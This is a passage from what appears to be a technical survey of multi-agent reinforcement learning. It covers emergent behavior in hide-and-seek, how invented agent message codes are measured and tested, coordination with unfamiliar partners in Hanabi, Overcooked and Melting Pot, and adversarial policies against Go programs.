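The researchers who built the game had predicted chasing and forts, and according to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages of play in 2019 surprised them. This makes sense, since they had put ramps in the game and let agents lock objects. Forts and ramp use pass the reward test for emergence but hardly pass the foresight test. Surfing clearly passes both. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told the magazine, and OpenAI's post mentions strategies that the team did not know the environment supported. In a variant of the game with food to collect, Baker and colleagues called a trapping strategy "completely surprising". These are recollections from after training, not predictions written down beforehand, but researchers have little reason to invent their own oversights.

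Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist skeptical of the work's usefulness, asked in the same article whether such results could still surprise anyone after *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*. He had a point, since by 2019 anyone who followed the field could have predicted that the agents would find something odd. But that prediction is of limited use to engineers, who need to know which odd behavior to test for.

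A bounded strategy space helps designers only if they can check every strategy in it. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that hide-and-seek had a bounded strategy space, so it could not have produced endless surprises. They thought play would probably not go beyond the six stages, though they had earlier thought the same about four. In the small version with one box and one ramp, people can work out the best play for both sides, and Chen and colleagues relied on this to judge when training had finished. But even the two warehouse robots had far too many joint policies to check.

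Surfing broke no rule of the simulated world. The seekers used the movement and grab actions exactly as the program defined them, and the designers knew both definitions. In that sense surfing was predictable from the start, like the behavior of the wall-following robot, but here the designers missed a consequence of rules they knew. A correct proof about this simulator would have had to treat surfing as possible, which would have made it wrong about any real floor.

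The designers could have found the cause of surfing without anticipating surfing, by checking whether the simulator obeys Newton's third law. Under that law, an agent that pushes itself forward must push backward on whatever it stands on. The check would have failed in the first step of the first game, hundreds of millions of games before a seeker rode a box. But the designers might well have accepted the failure, because the missing force makes no difference to an agent walking on a floor that cannot move.

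## Messages that agents invent, and attempts to read them, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI's researchers could spot box surfing by watching a seeker slide across the floor, but a strategy that works through messages is harder to see. Designers sometimes give a team of agents a communication channel without a code, and the agents develop their own during training. Researchers call this emergent communication. An invented code passes the reward test for emergence because no reward term concerns the content of the messages. It only partly passes the foresight test because designers who add a channel expect some code to develop, though not the particular one they get.

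### Two ways to train a channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods. The first treats sending a message as an action. Each agent's network scores every possible move and every possible message, and the agent usually picks the highest-scoring move and message. The sender learns only from the reward that follows. This causes a deadlock early in training, because a message brings no reward until the receiver responds to it correctly, and the receiver gains nothing by responding until the messages mean something.

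A small game shows how complete the deadlock can be. Robot 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Robot 2 sees another random bit s₂, receives the message and chooses a₂, which is also 0 or 1. The team's reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

or +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. If robot 2 knew s₁, it could win every time. As long as it ignores the message, it wins half the time, and the average reward is 0 whatever robot 1 sends. The learning algorithm has no reason to prefer one message to another.

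The second method replaces the message, during training only, with a real number m that runs straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The algorithm can then calculate how the receiver's error L₂ would change if m were slightly larger, and use the result to correct the sender's weights θ₁:

∂L₂/∂θ₁ = ∂L₂/∂m · ∂m/∂θ₁

This correction depends on what robot 2 saw and did, so in the bit game the corrections no longer cancel out. The method relies heavily on centralized training because it needs both networks at once.

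After training, the agents can send only bits: 1 if the sender's output x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. To prepare for this, the researchers added random noise ε to x during training and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1:

m = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + ε))

With noise, the outputs separated into two clusters instead of staying bunched in the middle of the range, where rounding to a bit loses information.

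The differentiable method usually did better. In one task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had four one-bit messages to tell the other which digit it was. The differentiable method produced a binary code for the ten digits, while the method that treats messages as actions failed. Another task was a riddle in which guards take prisoners one at a time to a room where a light switch is their only means of communication, and a prisoner must announce when all have been there. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. Foerster and colleagues wrote the strategy out as a short decision tree, in which the switch shows whether one or two prisoners have already visited. With four prisoners, agents that treated messages as actions and did not share weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement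 Learning with Communication* (2022) lists 22 differentiable methods and 10 of the other kind.

### Codes that work but do not resemble language

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents invent codes that people can understand. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that agents did so only under tight restrictions. In their game, an answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. A questioner cannot see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as color and shape. The two agents take turns sending symbols, two each.

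| Restriction | Correct on new objects | How the agents used the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | 25.6% | The answerer mostly ignored the questions and named the whole object with a pair of symbols |
| 3 symbols for questions, 12 for answers | 38.5% | The first question identified the task, and the two answers had meaning only as a pair |
| 3 symbols for questions, 4 for answers, and no memory for the answerer | 74.4% | Each question asked for one attribute, and each answer gave its value |

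All three teams scored 100% on the training objects, so those scores did not show which code was readable. In the first setting, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle. The test on new objects was small, using only a fifth of the 64 objects, or about 13.

Invented codes can also be much longer than necessary, so the length of a learned message is a poor guide to how much information it contains. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker to name 1,000 items, some far more common than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The most efficient code would average 2.29 symbols per message, and English words average 3.68 on the same measure. The agents averaged 29.40, and the most common items had the longest messages. Training did not penalize length, and even untrained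 listener networks distinguished long messages more easily. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, the average fell to 7.22.

### Whether the receiver is listening

An agent may always send the same symbol for "blue" without the receiver using it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two properties. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behavior. The probes in the Capture the Flag experiment raised a similar problem, because a network can contain information that the agent never uses.

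One measure of signaling is the mutual information between the message M and the sender's observation O:

I(M; O) = Σ p(m, o) · log₂[p(m, o) / (p(m) · p(o))], summed over all m and o

It is 0 if the two are independent. To measure listening, a tester holds the receiver's history h fixed, puts message m into the channel with a chosen probability q(m), and records how much the receiver's action probabilities change:

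C(h) = Σ q(m) · π₂(a | h, m) · log₂[π₂(a | h, m) / π̄₂(a | h)], summed over all m and a

Here π̄₂(a | h) is the average of π₂(a | h, m) over the messages, weighted by q. Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the causal influence of communication, which uses the sender's own message probabilities as q. Equal weights are safer when the sender would always choose the same symbol, because the sender's own probabilities would give every other message zero weight and leave nothing to compare.

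Suppose that robot 1 in the warehouse sends A when an aisle is clear and B when it is blocked, and that each happens half the time. The combinations (A, clear) and (B, blocked) each have probability ½, and the other two never occur, so

I(M; O) = ½ · log₂[½ / (½ · ½)] + ½ · log₂[½ / (½ · ½)] = 1 bit

This is the most that two symbols can carry. But robot 2 has its own camera on the aisle. It goes around when the camera shows a blockage and drives in when it doesn't, whatever robot 1 sends. Take a history h in which the camera shows a blockage. Robot 2 goes around with probability 1 after A and with probability 1 after B, so the average is also 1, and with equal weights

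C(h) = ½ · 1 · log₂(1/1) + ½ · 1 · log₂(1/1) = 0

The result is the same when the aisle is clear. The signaling is perfect, but robot 2 does not listen. A recording of an ordinary shift would not show this, because robot 2 goes around after every B and drives in after every A. The tester has to send the wrong symbol to find this out.

Recordings can also fail to show that an agent is using the messages it receives. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, two players play a game whose payoffs change at random every round. One truthfully announces its move, and the other chooses the best reply. The second player relies on the message, but because the best reply changes with the payoffs, each reply follows each announcement equally often over many rounds, and the recording shows no connection between them.

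Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents often sent messages that reflected their own next moves but had little effect on the other agent. Two agents saw the payoffs of a randomly generated game, exchanged messages and then moved. When each had two possible moves, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Yet in 89% of games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. With eight possible moves, this was true in 99.9% of games.

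The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The mutual information was still 0.20, so useful communication could not have caused it. It arose because the same layers of the network computed both the move and the message, and it fell to 0.03 when each had a separate network. The receivers also had little to gain from listening, because they could predict the other agent's move almost as well from the payoffs alone.

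*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that this problem hardly arises in games where agents can succeed only by passing information. It becomes serious when agents can also see and act for themselves, as robots do.

### Swapping, silencing and corrupting messages

A swap test replaces one symbol with another that the team also uses and leaves everything else unchanged. It gives direct evidence of cause and effect, but a single swap may miss effects that appear many steps later. A positive result can also mean little, because one message that changes behavior is enough to meet the original definition of positive listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". A useful test therefore has to measure how often messages change actions and by how much.

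Silencing the channel is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. Neural networks often behave badly on unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver that never encountered an empty channel in training may fail even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second team without a channel and comparing the rewards. If the team with a channel does better, its messages are probably useful. If the two do equally well, the team with a channel may still depend on its messages, since the other team may have found another way to coordinate.

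Corruption tests show how a team copes with bad messages. Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025), in *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, trained three simulated drones to fly in a V with perfect communication, then gave them corrupted, outdated or manipulated messages. They also built a filter that learns the normal pattern from 100 undisturbed flights and replaces suspicious messages with estimates based on earlier ones. The best version of the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. However, these drones sent their positions, which change smoothly, so a sudden jump is suspicious. The filter might work much less well on an invented code, which may jump from one symbol to another at any time.

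### Reading the parts of a message

People can understand "red square" without having met that combination before, because each word contributes its own meaning. Linguists call this compositionality. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, measured one form of it for messages of L symbols:

score = (1/L) · Σ [I(sⱼ; first attribute) − I(sⱼ; second attribute)] / H(sⱼ), summed over positions j

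For the symbol sⱼ in each position, the "first attribute" is the one it gives the most information about, and the "second attribute" is the one it gives the next most about. H(sⱼ) is the symbol's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. The score is 1 if the first symbol gives only the color and the second only the shape, and 0 if every symbol gives equal information about both.

The researchers expected codes with a clearer structure to work better on new combinations. But at least one of three measures of compositionality correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting they examined closely, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had compositionality scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Compositional codes did have some advantages. Of those scoring above 0.5, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations, and new agents learned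 compositional codes more easily. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) used hand-made codes to show that even the advantage in learning depends on the task. So a team can handle new situations with a code that has no symbol-by-symbol dictionary. Kottur and colleagues had seen better results with the readable code, but Chaabouni and colleagues warn that small sets of objects encourage memorized codes that fail on anything new.

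A program can look for regular parts in a code that has them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that searches messages grouped by a property of the image the speaker saw, such as whether it contained a circle. The program finds positions where all messages in a group have the same symbol, then discards those where every group has the same symbol. The remaining patterns are candidate rules, and the researchers found patterns that matched image properties. These rules are evidence of signaling only, because the program does not check how a listener responds.

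All these methods depend on discrete symbols, which a researcher can list and count. Many channels instead carry continuous vectors (lists of real numbers), and the same vector may never occur twice. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the two in a four-agent pursuit game by training a classifier to predict each agent's action from the messages it had received. The classifier was most accurate with continuous vectors and almost as accurate with strings of bits. The paper treats this accuracy as a measure of listening, but the classifier would also have predicted robot 2's route from messages that robot 2 ignored.

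### What robot and drone teams send

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) is the most informative recent study of a code invented by a team of robots. The researchers simulated three pairs of robots in which one robot has information that the other needs. At each decision, the sender can choose one of four symbols. The researchers compared learned codes with a code they wrote and with pairs that had no channel, training each version 25 times.

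| Pair of robots | Hand-written code | Learned code | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone guides a ground vehicle to one of four sectors | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Two arms move a bar, and one of them cannot see the target or the bar | 93.6% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The humanoids need no messages because each can sense through the object where its partner is going. The 0% success rate of the drone and vehicle without messages exaggerates the value of messages, since a scripted vehicle with no communication channel reached the goal 24.2% of the time.

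On the arms, the hand-written code succeeded, which proves that four symbols are enough, yet the learned code was statistically no better than silence. When Chauhan and Bera started training from the networks of a pair that used the hand-written code, so that the receiver already responded to messages, success rose to 85.7%. This fits the deadlock between sender and receiver, although these pairs also started with trained movements and had twice as much training in total. The ranking from 2016 did not hold on the arms either. Treating messages as actions clearly beat silence, with 69.1% success, but the two differentiable methods tested did not.

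For the drone and the vehicle, the researchers compared the symbols with possible meanings over 48 episodes per training run. The symbols carried information about the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer, about equally, and a little about distance and elapsed time. A decoder that guessed the sector from the symbol was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. The decoder did poorly even though the vehicle reaches its goal 98% of the time using these symbols, probably because the symbols mix place and steering, so the same symbol can go with different sectors depending on where the vehicle is.

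Farooq and Iqbal studied larger teams in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). In their main experiment, five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets, and each can send one of 128 symbols to drones within eight cells. As a step toward formal checking, the researchers trained decision trees to copy the networks that control the drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Two other kinds of team sent continuous vectors and were about equally successful at the task. When the researchers sorted those vectors into 128 groups, the trees matched the networks 86.3% and 84.7% of the time. Trees trained on the raw vectors matched 85.1% of the time, so the sorting does not explain the gap. Policies that use discrete messages were easier for a simple model to copy, which helps anyone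 trying to read them.

It is less clear how much the content of the drones' messages matters. Adding information about communication raised the trees' accuracy from 89.4% to 94.7%, but that information included the number of drones within range, which the trees used more than any other feature except the distance to the nearest target. Farooq and Iqbal also checked whether a drone that receives a message has at least a 70% probability of later changing its action. The trees passed, but a searching drone often changes direction anyway. Showing that the message caused the change would require repeating the same flight with a different message.

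### Why one team's dictionary does not fit another

Four symbols can stand for four sectors in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the reward does not favor any of them. Which one a team learns depends on accidents of training, as with other conventions between agents that train together. If codes differed only in this way, relabeling the symbols would be enough to translate between them.

Chauhan and Bera tested this by pairing each drone with the vehicles from the other 24 training runs, which gave 600 combinations. Vehicles reached the goal 98.0% of the time with their own drone and 14.4% of the time with another. Messages from the wrong drone were worse than none, since the scripted vehicle without a channel reached the goal 24.2% of the time. The drop is also good evidence that the vehicles were using the messages.

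Relabeling hardly helped. The best single relabeling recovered about 17% of the lost success, and one that changed with the situation recovered about 15%. Even a deliberately shuffled relabeling, which should have been useless, recovered 9%. The researchers estimated with 95% confidence that at least 77% of the loss remained, so the codes differ in more than their labels. One drone's symbol might mostly indicate a sector while another's mostly indicates a turn, and swapping symbols cannot convert one code into the other. The decoder also failed on codes from other runs. It identified the sector 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after relabeling, while always guessing the most common sector would have been right 44.5% of the time. Researchers therefore have to build a new dictionary after every training run, and a safety argument that relies on what a symbol means applies only to the run it came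 from.

Designers can avoid some of this by choosing the messages themselves. According to *Latent Telepathy* (2026), robots in current multi-robot systems send their present or intended positions. The study also considers richer messages, such as a vector that summarizes the robot's current camera image or predicts the next one. The designers fix one message function for all robots before the team starts training, so the code cannot differ between training runs. But people cannot look up the meaning of these vectors either, and each team still has to learn how to respond to them, so a tester has to change the messages and see how the receivers react.

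## How co-trained agents fail with new partners, opponents and team sizes

Chauhan and Bera's drones failed with vehicles from other training runs because the two used different message codes. Teams that exchange no messages have the same problem, since agents that train together also settle on who goes first, which side to pass on and who does which job, and a newcomer does not know these conventions.

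*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) calls the general problem ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with capable teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything beforehand. The paper compares this to strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or knows first aid. To compare two candidate agents, it proposes removing a random member from a team that already does a task well and putting each candidate in the empty place in turn. The better teammate is the candidate whose teams score higher over many such trials. This measures an individual agent, whereas the reward in ordinary training measures only how well one set of agents works together.

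### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a narrower problem, in which designers agree on a learning algorithm, train their agents separately and then pair them for the first time. In their simplest example, two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing.

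In self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1. Now take two agents from separate pairs, each of which settled on one of the nine at random. They both hold any particular lever with probability (1/9)², and there are nine such levers, so their expected reward is

9 × (1/9)² × 1 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

Two agents that have not trained together earn 0.9 if both choose the odd lever. They can do this without prior agreement because it is the only lever that differs from all the others. Agents trained together through self-play avoid it because they can always earn 0.1 more by both choosing another lever.

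Other-Play is a change to self-play that stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices. In each training game, the algorithm relabels the partner's view of the game at random, in a way that leaves the rules unchanged. It then looks for the policies with the highest average return:

maximize E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))] over random relabelings φ

J is the expected return, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabeling. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. If both agents pick the odd lever with probability p, the objective becomes

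J = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1. In the experiment, with 30 training runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with new partners.

Other-Play requires designers to supply the list of relabelings, and it only helps if the options really differ. With ten identical levers, strangers can expect an average reward of only 0.1. Numbers painted on the levers might help, since many players would choose lever 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) removes this help in a repeated version of the game for language models by giving each player its own random numbering. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls the original argument for Other-Play's optimality informal, and restates the task as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels.

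### Hanabi with other agents and with people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. There are five colors, and players have to play the cards of each color in numerical order. Each correct card scores a point, up to 25. A player can use a turn to give a partner a hint about the colors or numbers in their hand. Three mistakes end the game.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three training runs per design. They then tested the agents in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

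| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict the drop to 2.52 with new partners. When two self-play agents were paired, one hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card," but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card." Other-Play randomly relabels the colors separately for each agent in every game, so no convention can depend on a particular color. Agents can still learn that a hint of any color means "play the fifth card," as the worst Other-Play partner did. Training agents to predict whether a card was playable helped more than Other-Play did, but that task was designed for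 Hanabi.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck with different agents, the Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on 3 and equally well on 2. The self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its score with people. Agents trained by the same method are therefore much easier partners than people the agent has never played with.

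### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, in a small population, or with a model of human play. They built that model from about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens.

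The self-play agents learned narrow strategies. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The agents trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the human's route.

Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two types. This analysis left out 41 games in which, for example, people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way, although robots will also meet people who test their limits. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06).

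Carroll and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that their results arose simply because playing with an erratic human model exposes an agent to more situations, whether or not the model resembles people. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later found in *OvercookedV2* that exposure to situations explains much of the gap between agents' scores with training partners and with separately trained partners. They collected positions from games between separately trained agents and started further self-play from them. No agent trained with a stranger, so separately trained agents could not develop shared conventions. Yet in the hardest of the original kitchens, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, while the score with training partners rose from 163 to 184. In another kitchen, the gap between the two scores shrank from 61 to 8 points, but in the ring-shaped kitchen it shrank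 only from 118 to 71.

Gessler and colleagues use a small game to separate the two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button that lights a numbered bulb, and Bob guesses the animal. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can guess correctly without any prior agreement with Alice. But a Bob trained by self-play fails with a new Alice because he has seen only a few of the bulbs. More varied training fixes this failure, but it cannot fix the one in the lever game, where both players know every lever and still disagree on which to choose.

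### Unfamiliar populations

A larger set of tests, Melting Pot, covers groups whose members may have conflicting interests. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, combined 21 game worlds with separately trained groups of bots to make about 85 tests. The agents under test first train with one another in a world, for a billion steps in the original experiments. They are then placed in the same world with bots they did not train with, as either the majority or the minority.

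Training on a shared reward had mixed effects. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if the other player also cooperates, agents trained on a shared reward did about as well in training as agents that each pursued their own reward. Their test scores were closer to those of an agent acting at random, because they had met only cooperators in training and the test bots could exploit them. But in a game where somebody has to clean a river so that berries will grow, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than random.

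*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition with 51 new tests in four of these worlds. Eight of the 23 final teams beat the best earlier method, but the ranking is weak evidence of progress in cooperation. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the top entries tended to do best in tests that did not require cooperation, and the winner reportedly used a hard-coded solution for these particular worlds. A successor contest tested agents built on language models, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) similarly found that few of them did well across very different settings.

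### Larger and smaller teams

Some policies cannot even run in a team of a different size. If a drone's network has 12 inputs, four for each of three partners, a fourth partner's data has nowhere to go. Graph networks and attention, two common network designs, remove this obstacle. They apply the same function v to the data oⱼ about each neighbor and then combine the results. Attention uses a weighted average:

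m = Σ wⱼ · v(oⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The score sⱼ measures how relevant neighbor j is, and the weights always add up to 1. The trained network can therefore run in a team of any size, and a reaction to one neighbor, such as turning away from the closest drone, may carry over to teams of other sizes.

The number of neighbors is harder to handle. Ten identical neighbors each get a weight of 1/10, so the average m is the same as for one neighbor, and this part of the network cannot distinguish ten drones from one. A graph network that adds the results instead of averaging them produces a total ten times as large, perhaps far outside the range that occurred in training. Designers can enter the number of neighbors as a separate input, but the network may still respond badly to numbers that did not occur in training. The decision trees that Farooq and Iqbal derived from drone policies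 relied heavily on the number of drones within range, so adding drones could change the trees' decisions even if everything else stays the same.

A network may process input about a larger team correctly and still have the wrong strategy for it. Trivedi and colleagues note that policies that work in small groups commonly fail in large ones, for example by overusing a shared resource. Suppose a patch grows back up to ten apples a day and each agent takes two a day. Four agents take eight, and the patch recovers. Six agents acting the same way take twelve, and eventually no apples are left.

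### A missing or exchanged role

Losing one agent can reduce a team's output by more than that agent's share of the work. If the second robot in the warehouse relay breaks down, the first can keep bringing parcels to the doorway as it learned to, but the team will deliver nothing. Stone and colleagues wanted a robot footballer to notice when the team it joins has no goalkeeper and to take that role. A policy trained in only one role would have had no incentive to learn this.

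Exchanging roles is also a problem for two robots trained with separate networks, because neither has practiced the other's half of the relay. If they share a network and an index number determines which half each robot runs, an engineer can exchange their roles by exchanging their numbers.

Melting Pot makes this weakness visible by choosing a policy for each place independently from the agents that trained together. The same specialist can therefore appear twice while another is missing. If N agents have N different jobs, the probability that N independent choices fill every job is

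N! / Nᴺ

which is 50% for two agents, 22% for three and 0.24% for eight. Another test fills every place with copies of one policy. In a game about running chemical reactions, one training method did well in ordinary play and in the other tests but poorly in this one. Leibo and colleagues concluded that some of its agents had learned specialized policies that relied on others behaving in a particular way. They recommend having several agents able to do each job, which costs some of the efficiency that specialization brings.

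### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In theory, new opponents should cause less trouble than new partners. Consider a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A perfect policy π* has a guaranteed minimum result V against every opposing policy σ:

J(π*, σ) ≥ V for all σ

Carroll and colleagues point out that a partner's mistake hurts the whole team, whereas an opponent's mistake can only improve an agent's result. But an opponent's mistake is guaranteed to do no harm only if the agent's policy is perfect, and a policy trained by self-play may be far from perfect in positions its training opponents never led it into.

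Attackers can look for such positions by keeping the finished policy fixed and training a new opponent against it. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this to the simulated wrestlers and penalty kickers of Bansal and colleagues, and the new opponents often won with movements that looked random. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used the same approach on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though it did not play Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

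Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same family, which exploits groups of stones arranged in a ring. A defense can therefore block every known attack without correcting the underlying error. Go should be an easy case because its rules are fixed and its programs are extremely strong on average. A program's rating summarizes its results against the opponents it has met, and KataGo was still vulnerable to an opponent trained to beat it.

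### Training for strangers

Three kinds of remedy are common for cooperative teams. The first is to train with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, trains one agent to cooperate with a collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions. The results depend on which partners the collection includes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human cook who used only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had all aimed for the highest score, so none had shown such a preference.

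Deliberately varied conventions can help agents play with new partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with the agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) than with an expert human partner. Records of human play also help. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents trained with these records did better with a mixed group of strangers than human experts with over 500 hours of practice did. The experts did clearly better than the agents when the partners were other experts, although the groups were small.

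The second remedy is to make arbitrary conventions useless, as Other-Play does. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) also gives agents something in common to coordinate on, by training them to attend to the same prominent objects as their partners. This consistently improved play with new partners.

The third approach is to train one agent in many environments. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained to handle any kitchen might need more general ways of cooperating, because a habit that fits one kitchen would fail in the next. Gessler and colleagues apply a similar idea within a single kitchen by varying the starting positions. Since an agent might fail because either its partner or its kitchen is new, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests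 new partners and new kitchens separately.

### How far the gap has closed

The original Overcooked mainly tested whether agents had experienced varied situations, so Gessler and colleagues built a version in which cooks have a limited view and only some of them can see the recipe. Cooks can also lose points for wrong dishes. None of the methods they tried in 2025 came close to eliminating the gap between agents' performance with their training partners and with new ones.

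Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, greatly raised the scores without training a neural network for the game. They asked language models to write a policy as an ordinary computer program that would cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to revise its program, which it could test only in games with copies of itself. The table gives average scores in the simpler of two kitchens for each kind of task, with cross-play scores in the last four columns.

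| How a cook can learn the recipe | Self-play, training partner | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Program by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch which ingredients the partner uses | 172 | 36 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
| Partner presses a costly button that reveals it | 154 | −55 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Work out a code from successful deliveries | 145 | −81 | −3 | 6 | 172 |

Programs from the same language model may cooperate partly because they share its tendencies. Programs from different models also worked together better than agents from the same earlier method did with each other, but those models were trained on much of the same human writing. Memorized solutions probably do not explain the result. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, but its programs beat every earlier method. The programs also did well in two kitchens designed for the study.

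When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to write a program that would score as high as possible with a copy of itself, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. These models were better at finding specialized conventions, which self-play training also finds.

In Hanabi, some methods have almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores but still do badly with other kinds of partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained human-like bots on more than 147,000 games between people. Chirra and colleagues used these bots and another that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players.

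| Agent | Same partner as in training | Cross-play | Human-like bots | Bot that follows written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

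Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. The agents in the last row learned by self-play with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices:

L = L_self-play + 0.2 · L_imitation

In Hanabi, agents trained by self-play with more random actions lose only 0.05 points in cross-play but about 20 with a convention-following bot. A small cross-play gap shows that a training method gives consistent results, but its agents may all share a convention that nobody else uses. The newest agents have largely overcome this problem, at least with bots. They scored higher with the convention-following bot than the 21.05 it scores with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues did not test them with people.

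### What a certificate covers

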